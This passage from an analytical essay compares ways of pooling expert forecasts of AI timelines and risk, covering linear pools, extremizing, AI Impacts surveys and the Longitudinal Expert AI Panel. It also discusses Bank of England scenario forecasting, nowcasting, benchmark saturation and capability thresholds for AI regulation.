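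A second problem is that nobody knows the prior. The geometric mean of the three experts' forecasts above is 11.6%. With a = 1.5, extremizing gives 4.5% if they started from 50%, because the evidence has moved them down, and 32% if they started from 1%, because it has moved them up. The skeptics and the concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate disagreed about the prior, so extremizing an estimate of AI risk would mostly restate one side's starting assumption.

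### When a pool is too wide

*Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) proved that averaging also makes whole distributions underconfident. A linear pool of calibrated forecasts is always too spread out unless the forecasts are identical. The proof uses the z-values from the fan charts, which record where the outcome fell in each forecast distribution. The pool's z-value is the average of its members' z-values, so an outcome at the 90th percentile of one distribution and the 50th of the other is at the 70th of an equally weighted pool. Calibrated forecasters' z-values are evenly spread, and averaging pulls them toward the middle, which means the pool's bands are too wide.

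They also showed that a linear pool is at least as spread out as its least spread-out member, so pooling can't fix forecasts that are too wide. Hall and Mitchell tested combining distributions on the inflation fan charts from the Bank of England and the National Institute. Both were too wide in the early years, and no positive weights in a linear pool could have corrected that.

Experts are more often overconfident, however, and then the pool's extra width is useful. Hall and Mitchell give the formula for an equal-weight linear pool:

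variance of pool = average of the experts' stated variances + variance of their best guesses

Suppose there are many experts, each with actual error variance E, and their errors have correlation r. Their average then has an error variance of about r × E, which is the variance the pooled distribution should have. Their best guesses scatter around the average with a variance of (1 − r) × E. The next table divides the pool's variance by r × E, so 1 is ideal and anything lower is too narrow.

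| Actual error variance ÷ stated variance | r = 0.6 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (calibrated) | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

Individual economists had ratios of 2 to 4 when forecasting one to two years ahead. At a ratio of 4 and a correlation of 0.6, the two faults nearly cancel and the linear pool has almost the right width. If the correlation is 0.9 instead, the pool is far too narrow, because experts who share their mistakes disagree too little to show how uncertain they should be. AI experts are probably overconfident and their errors certainly overlap, so making their pool narrower would be a mistake.

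Gneiting and Ranjan propose other formulas that can widen or narrow a pooled distribution as needed. They tested these on daily temperatures at Seattle–Tacoma Airport and on stock returns, where frequent new outcomes make it possible to estimate how much to adjust. AGI forecasts have no such record of outcomes, so the adjustment can't be estimated this way.

### Averaging dates or averaging probabilities

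Suppose two experts' distributions for AGI's arrival date are bell curves, one centered on 2030 and the other on 2060, each with a standard deviation of five years. We could average their probabilities for each year or their dates at each percentile. Averaging the dates gives a bell curve centered on 2045, also with a standard deviation of five years.

| Chance that AGI arrives | Averaging probabilities | Averaging dates |
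|---|---|---|
| By 2035 | 42% | 2% |
| Between 2040 and 2050 | 2% | 68% |
| After 2055 | 42% | 2% |

Averaging dates makes the 2040s the most likely decade, although neither expert expects AGI then. A government that relied on the result would think it had at least ten years to prepare, even though one of the two experts expects AGI by about 2030. The logarithmic pool has the same problem in this case, because for whole distributions it takes the geometric mean of the curves, and the geometric mean of two equally wide bell curves is a third bell curve halfway between them.

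Some researchers recommend averaging at each percentile because it avoids the excess width of a linear pool. That is sensible when experts are estimating the same thing with some noise. If one economist expects 2% inflation and another expects 3%, the truth may well be 2.5%. But people who expect AGI in 2030 usually have a different theory from those who expect it in 2060. The first group tends to think that automating AI research will quickly lead to automating everything else, and the second group doubts this. If either theory is roughly right, AGI is unlikely to arrive midway between the two dates.

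Averaging the probabilities also gives a median of 2045, so reporting only the median discards the information that this method preserves.

### How much the wording mattered in 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The survey tested how wording and pooling affect the answers more thoroughly than any other AI survey has, but its forecasts are now mostly of historical interest. The pooled forecast was that AI would need 27 years to be able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, and about three years later AI had played a large part in solving two.

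The definitions don't easily explain the gap between the survey's dates of 2047 for machines that beat humans at every task and 2116 for the automation of every occupation. Both questions concerned machines that work better and more cheaply than people, and both included instructions to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause. They note that only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume no major disruption to science. The question about occupations came after questions about four jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and after respondents had named a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about difficult cases may have led them to give later dates.

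The survey also varied how it asked for forecasts. Half the respondents gave the probability that machines would reach a milestone by certain years, and the other half gave the years by which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. For the question about tasks, the probability reached 50% in 34 years with the first form and in 17 years with the second. A consistent person would give the same distribution either way. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the survey's first round, found the same kind of effect in all its forecasting questions and no clear guidance on which form was more accurate. Both rounds averaged the results from the two forms.

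For extinction, the choice of average mattered at least as much as the wording. These are the answers to three versions of the question, each of which went to different people:

| Cause of human extinction or similar permanent disempowerment | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

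AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% that AI advances would cause extinction, but a median of 10% that losing control of AI would. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction. The mean answer to the first question was 16%, more than three times the median, so a newspaper could accurately report either 5% or 16% as what AI researchers think.

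Adamczewski (2024) reanalyzed the timing data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Grace and colleagues had fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the probabilities. Adamczewski used more flexible curves, which barely changed the combined forecast, and took the median probability for each year instead of the mean. He also combined the answers about tasks and occupations, giving the two questions equal weight.

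| Question | Average | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His recalculation of the mean for occupations gives 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The 2843 in the table comes from averaging probabilities when some respondents think full automation may never happen or is many centuries away. Their low probabilities keep the mean below 80% long after most other respondents' probabilities are close to 100%. Averaging the dates would have been far worse. Among people who gave a year for a 50% chance of automating every occupation, the median answer was 70 years away and the mean was 784,000 years away, because a few had entered enormous numbers. The geometric mean of odds also failed, because for nearly every year many of the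 fitted curves were practically at 0 or 1.

Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is an improvement. He chose it mainly because it gives the same result whether one pools the dates or the probabilities. For 2080, the answers on occupations form one cluster near 0% and another near 100%, so the median depends on which cluster is slightly larger. It could move a long way if a few respondents changed their answers. The mean would move only a little, so it is safer when opinion is split, provided nobody reads much into its far tail.

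He is more confident about combining the two questions, for a practical reason. Of the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the survey, six gave only the earlier date, for tasks, and one gave both dates. This small sample suggests that readers who get two numbers pick one. A combined date of 2073 prevents this, but it isn't a better estimate, because the survey doesn't show that the truth lies between the answers to the two wordings.

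### What the current panel publishes

For quantities such as benchmark scores, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks each panelist for a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, fitted a distribution to each person's three numbers and combined the distributions into a linear pool. They then used the variance formula above to separate individual uncertainty from disagreement. Across the questions in the first three surveys, experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and differences between experts accounted for 51%.

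In one survey question, experts forecast the share of American working hours that would involve help from generative AI in 2030. The median forecast was 18%. The middle half of the typical expert's distribution ran from 9 to 28% (taking the median of each quartile across experts), while the middle half of the pooled distribution ran from 7.3 to 34.6%. The pool is wider because it includes the chance that the typical expert is wrong and another is right. If disagreement between experts makes up half the pool's variance, the pool's standard deviation is about 1.4 times that of an average expert.

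The panel's best-known result is a pair of quartiles for AGI, 2039 and 2065, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2026. Each quartile is the median of individual answers, so the pair describes a typical expert's uncertainty and leaves out most of the disagreement between experts. If opinions about AGI differ as much as opinions about the other questions, a proper pool would have about twice the variance. On the rough curve fitted earlier to the panel's answers, doubling the variance raises the chance of AGI within four years from about 1% to about 5%.

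Murphy and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, citing Ranjan and Gneiting, that a linear pool isn't necessarily the most accurate way to combine forecasts. A linear pool is still a reasonable choice for a panel that may well be overconfident.

### A structure for AI surveys

A survey of AI timelines should start with a fixed definition and, as far as possible, a fixed group of people. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* points out that an aggregate forecast can change simply because different people are answering. Between 2022 and 2023, the AI Impacts survey's forecast date for machines that beat humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, while the survey expanded from two publication venues to six. Grace and colleagues found that the expansion made no notable difference, but surveying the same people each time makes the comparison much easier.

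The organizers should then ask each important question in several forms and assign the forms at random. AI Impacts does this because its earlier surveys showed that answers depend on wording, according to its *FAQ*. The current panel's AGI question asked for years, and in 2023 asking for years produced dates half as far away as asking for probabilities. The panel's forecast of 2050 might therefore have been noticeably later if the question had asked for probabilities. The organizers could easily test this by giving half the panel a list of years and asking for the probability of AGI by each one.

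Such a list would also give fuller distributions. A government most needs to know the chance of AGI in the next three years, but quartiles don't give this directly, so the estimate depends on the curve the analyst fits. One respondent in 2023 gave a 90% chance by a date 150 years away, and the fitted curve turned this into 99.98%. Errors like that had little effect on the 2023 totals, but an estimated 1 or 2% chance in the near future could easily be an artefact of the curve. Surveyors should ask for the near-term chance directly, along with the chance that AGI never arrives.

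Before pooling forecasts, the organizers should show the main groups separately. The skeptics and the concerned group ended their debate with medians of 0.12% and 20%. The mean is 10% and the geometric mean of odds is 1.7%, and neither group would accept either as its own view. The current panel reports experts, superforecasters and the public separately, which also keeps the much larger public sample from outweighing the experts. Among the experts, Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists. Grouping people by how they reach their forecasts would be more informative, for example by whether they extrapolate benchmarks or expect automated research to speed up everything else.

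If a single distribution is needed, the evidence favors averaging probabilities, weighting the different approaches equally, and not extremizing the result. The Philadelphia Fed publishes equal-weight averages of its panelists' probabilities for growth and inflation. The headline should include the spread. Adamczewski suggests giving two dates instead of one, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, and reporting how much the experts disagreed. In his analysis, a quarter of them put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

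## Using scenarios and current data when forecasts are weak

A range from 2048 to 2103 may fairly summarize what AI researchers expect, but a government can't use it to decide what to do next year. Central banks have had the same trouble with their own forecasts, especially since the inflation of 2021 to 2023. They have responded by relying less on a single forecast and more on scenarios, which describe what would happen under stated assumptions, and on better estimates of current conditions.

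### Bernanke's review of the Bank of England

In 2023 the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), compared the Bank's record with those of other central banks. The table gives the root mean squared error, in percentage points, of their year-ahead inflation forecasts.

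| Central bank | 2015 to 2019 | Early 2020 to early 2021 | Mid-2021 to autumn 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.41 | 1.30 | 3.07 |
| Norway | 1.02 | 0.71 | 3.63 |
| New Zealand | 0.65 | 0.46 | 4.22 |
| England | 0.64 | 1.02 | 4.60 |
| Euro area | 0.67 | 0.96 | 4.99 |
| Sweden | 0.38 | 1.12 | 5.01 |

The Bank was in the middle of the group in all three periods, and Bernanke saw little reason to single it out for criticism. Sweden's central bank had the smallest errors in the calm years and the largest in the crisis, while Norway's went from last place to second. Later, *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) found the Bank's inflation forecasts still accurate relative to common benchmarks, and the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) found that neither outside forecasters nor several statistical models would have done better over the past decade.

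That is limited comfort when everyone was wrong by three to five points. According to a UK Parliament transcript, Bernanke told MPs he doubted his recommendations would have helped much during the inflation surge. Even oil traders with billions of dollars at stake had not expected prices to stay high for so long.

His recommendations were mostly about how the Bank makes and uses its forecasts. He found outdated software, unwieldy models and a habit of making small adjustments to the previous forecast, which can make the Bank slow to notice that the economy has changed. He also pointed out that the central forecast assumed interest rates would follow the path implied by financial markets and the government would do only what it had already announced, so it was not quite a prediction. In August 2022 the Bank therefore assumed that the government would not help households with their energy bills,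 although nearly everyone expected it to, and forecast high inflation and a long recession.

Bernanke advised the Bank to stop publishing fan charts. The inflation fans had passed some calibration tests, but he thought the committee had little data to support how it adjusted their width and skew, and the public hardly noticed the charts. Most of the other central banks did not publish them. He suggested instead publishing the record of past errors, a discussion of the main risks and a few alternative scenarios. A fan chart can show that inflation might reach 5%, but a scenario can also show why it would and how the Bank might respond.

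The Bank of England promised in April 2024 to act on all twelve recommendations. By 2026 it presented its forecast as a baseline that a majority of committee members found reasonable, and no longer as the committee's "best collective judgement". In February 2026 the Bank expected inflation to fall to 2.0% by the third quarter. After war in the Middle East pushed up energy prices, it moved away from a single forecast in April (Reuters, 2026) and published three scenarios. In the two milder ones, inflation peaked at a little over 3.5%. In the third, energy prices stayed very high, wages and other prices followed, and inflation peaked at over 6% (Bank of England, *Monetary Policy Report*, 2026).

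The Bank of England's November *Monetary Policy Report* returned to a central projection, with inflation reaching about 5% in mid-2027, between the mild scenarios and the severe one. It also included two alternatives, one with higher energy prices and one with weaker demand, and showed how interest rates might respond to each. The earlier scenarios were a reasonable guide once the war had begun, but the February forecast had given no such warning.

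### Can anyone grade a scenario?

*The Bernanke Review*, a collection of responses edited by Aikman and Barwell, contains several objections to the change. David Aikman, a former Bank economist, notes that people could check over many years whether inflation fell inside the fan's bands as often as predicted. It is much less clear how to hold the Bank to account for a scenario that it never called likely. Charles Goodhart, a former member of the committee, thinks the choice of scenarios is even more arbitrary than the shape of a fan.

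Richard Barwell objects that policy should depend on all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and scenarios alone don't include those probabilities. For example, the weighted average of peak inflation across April's three scenarios would have been about 3.8% if the severe one had a 10% chance, and 4.8% if it had a 50% chance. Ben Nabarro, an economist at Citi, worries that using several scenarios makes it easier for committee members to "duck" the hard questions. Two members who disagree about whether inflation will last can both approve a report that includes both possibilities.

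A scenario includes a claim about cause and effect, which economists can test by rerunning an old forecast with actual energy prices. The Bank has done this for inflation's peak of 11.1% in late 2022, which was more than 8 percentage points above its forecasts from mid-2021. Energy prices explained about half of the error, and other global shocks explained most of the rest. But these shocks didn't fully explain why inflation then stayed high. The Bank concluded that its models probably treated wages and prices wrongly, which it could not have learned by counting how often inflation fell outside the range in its fan charts.

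This doesn't test whether the Bank chose the right scenarios. Aikman and colleagues suggest comparing the scenarios with a statistical distribution, which would show whether the set leaves out outcomes that past data make plausible. The simplest way to supply the missing weights is to ask each member for the probability of each scenario, which would also reveal where members disagree.

### Economists' forecasts for three speeds of AI progress

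Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, did ask for probabilities. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, along with AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. The scenarios describe what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030, whether or not companies have adopted it:

- In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
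- In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people.
- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It can finish years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

The economists then forecast average American GDP growth for 2025 to 2029 under each scenario.

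| AI progress by 2030 | Average probability | Median growth forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% |

They also forecast growth without assuming any scenario, and the median was 2.5%. By the law of total probability, the two sets of answers should agree. Expected growth is the growth in each scenario multiplied by the scenario's probability, added up:

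0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.47

The match is close but only approximate, because the law applies to means and these growth figures are medians. Karger and colleagues also checked the answers for consistency and asked people to reconsider conflicting ones, so the match isn't independent evidence that the economists reasoned well.

A reader can use the formula to replace either the economists' view of AI or their view of growth. Raising the chance of rapid progress to 50%, and reducing the other two chances in proportion, increases expected growth only to 2.8%. Keeping the chance of rapid progress at 14% but assuming it would bring growth of 30% a year, as some researchers have proposed, increases expected growth to 6.2%.

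Two people can also give the same overall forecast for different reasons. Suppose Ann and Ben both expect 2.3% growth without rapid AI progress. Ann gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 3.3% growth if it happens. Ben gives it a 10% chance but expects 6.3%. Both forecast 2.7% overall, so an ordinary survey would show them agreeing. If rapid progress then happened, Ann would raise her forecast by 0.6 points and Ben would raise his by 3.6.

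Karger and colleagues used the conditional forecasts to split the variance in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 by source. Disagreement about the speed of AI progress accounted for 0.3% of it, and disagreement about growth at a given speed for 16.1%. Nearly all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham's argument that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about AI.

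Despite the 0.3%, the economists disagreed about AI. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a probability below 17%, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. The probability of rapid progress ranged from 6.7% at the lower quartile to 20% at the upper one. Because the typical economist expected rapid progress to add about 1 percentage point to growth, that 13-point gap changes the growth forecast by only about 0.13 points. The same disagreement would change growth forecasts far more among people who expect AI to transform the economy.

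The growth forecasts are therefore the part to question. The Philadelphia panel took years to recognize the productivity boom of the 1990s, and no economist has seen an economy in which machines outperform people at most tasks. Karger and colleagues suggest that the survey may have anchored respondents by prominently showing them past growth, and may have missed people with the most extreme views. Even so, AI specialists and superforecasters expected only 3.7% growth by 2030 in the rapid scenario. The economists' most common reason for caution, that companies take a long time to adopt new technology, is also a good one.

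The 14% estimate for rapid progress is probably out of date. A separate panel surveyed in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability, though the panel's growth forecasts were much the same. Only one scenario can occur, so only the forecasts for that scenario can be checked against outcomes.

### Estimating the present

Economists often recognize a recession only months after it has started. Nowcasting shortens this delay by estimating the current state of the economy from business surveys, monthly sales and other data available before the official GDP figure.

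The usual method gives each piece of information a weight that depends on how reliable it is. If an earlier forecast F has error variance v and a new indicator implies growth of S with error variance w, the best combined estimate is

(F / v + S / w) / (1 / v + 1 / w)

Suppose a model forecast 2% growth for this quarter, with a typical error of 2 points. Data for the first month then point to −2%, with the same typical error. If the errors are independent, combining the two gives an estimate of 0%. If the second and third months also point to −2%, the estimate falls to −0.7% and then to −1%, and its typical error shrinks from 2 points to 1. An economist who had failed to predict the downturn would still recognize it weeks before the first official figure.

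The Bank of England uses statistical models of this kind for the first two quarters of its forecasts. During the inflation surge, its error was 1.23 points one quarter ahead, compared with 4.60 a year ahead. The shorter forecast was more accurate largely because three quarters of the year it covered were already over. A nowcast is likewise meant to replace as much prediction as possible with measurement. It still depends on the quality of the data, and early GDP figures are often revised.

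A nowcast for AI would need measurements that differ clearly between slow and rapid progress. Karger and colleagues' survey shows what economists expected several of them to be in 2030:

| Measure | Latest figure in the survey | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours assisted by generative AI | 3.35% (2024) | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% |
| AI's share of American electricity use | 1% (2024) | 2.3% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
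| Workers' share of economic output | 55.5% (2025) | 55% | 54% | 52% |
| GDP growth, five-year average | 2.4% (2025) | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |

GDP growth would be a poor signal of which scenario is unfolding. The economists' combined distributions for the scenarios overlap so much that average growth of 4% should raise the probability of rapid progress only from 14% to a little under 20%. AI use at work and electricity consumption would distinguish the scenarios much better. But when the survey began in October 2025, its latest figures for both were from 2024 and so at least nine months old.

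Direct tests of AI are faster, since METR can measure a model's time horizon in as little as a week or two. But even a short delay matters when progress is fast. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as METR reported in November 2026, the current figure is about 1.8 times the one measured three months ago.

Tests of AI also stop measuring progress well when models become too good at them. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, the first generation of models scores 50%, and each new generation triples the odds of success. The next five scores will be 75%, 90%, 96.4%, 98.8% and 99.6%. Progress is as fast at the end as at the beginning, but the last gain is only 0.8 points, less than the typical chance error of about 1.1 points. An official who watched only this score would conclude that progress had nearly stopped.

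METR ran into this problem in 2026 with time horizons above 16 hours. The remedy is to introduce a harder test before the old one saturates and run both on the same models for a while to link the results. Harder tests take longer to develop as AI improves, because they need longer tasks, and timing a person on a four-month task takes at least four months.

### Thresholds and dates

A law that takes effect on 1 January 2030 works well only if legislators have guessed correctly how capable AI will be by then. They can avoid relying on that guess by having the law take effect when AI reaches a measured level of capability, whether that happens before or after 2030.

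Waiting until a threshold is crossed can leave too little time to prepare. Central banks face this problem because a change in interest rates takes many months to affect inflation. In April 2026 the Bank of England kept its interest rate at 3.75% because it could not stop inflation from rising over the next few months, and it watched for signs that wages and other prices were rising in response to energy prices. In November it raised the rate to 4%, although it had still seen little evidence of this. If it had waited for clear evidence, the increase might have come too late.

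The same arithmetic applies to AI. A government might want inspections in place before AI can complete tasks that take a person 640 hours, or about four months of full-time work. It might plan to start preparing when the measured time horizon reaches 40 hours, about the level METR reported in November 2026. (Both thresholds are illustrative.) Going from 40 to 640 hours takes four doublings. The government would need 2 months to get a reliable measurement, 3 months to decide, and 12 months to write the rules and hire and train inspectors, for a total of 17 months.

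time to spare = 4 × doubling time − 17 months

| Doubling time | Warning | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 28 months | 11 months |
| 4 months | 16 months | −1 month |
| 3.6 months | 14.4 months | −2.6 months |
| 2 months | 8 months | −9 months |

The inspectors would be ready nearly a year early at the long-run doubling time of about seven months, but almost three months late at the rate METR reported in November. The government needs to know roughly how quickly AI will get from one level to the other, not when it will reach either. This is easier to forecast than the arrival date of AGI because the forecast covers one or two years instead of decades. It can still go wrong, most obviously if AI starts to speed up its own development after the threshold.

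A lower threshold gives more warning. Starting at 20 hours would add one doubling of warning time, or 3.6 months at the recent rate, and the inspectors would be ready with a month to spare. The government would have had to start at a time horizon of about 1.8 hours to be safe against a doubling time of two months, and GPT-5 passed that level in August 2025. But by starting that early, the government would prepare for many dangers that never arrive.

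Companies can also plan for a fixed date, and nobody can postpone it by withholding a test result or keeping a strong model private. A law that takes effect at a threshold therefore needs compulsory testing, including of unreleased models, and could include a date by which it takes effect even if the threshold has not been met.

The government can also shorten the preparation by starting the slow parts now and leaving the costly restrictions until the threshold is reached. If drafting the rules and training a first group of inspectors in advance cuts the remaining preparation from 12 months to 6, the whole response takes 11 months. The government would then be ready more than three months early at the recent rate of progress, but still three months late if the doubling time fell to two months.
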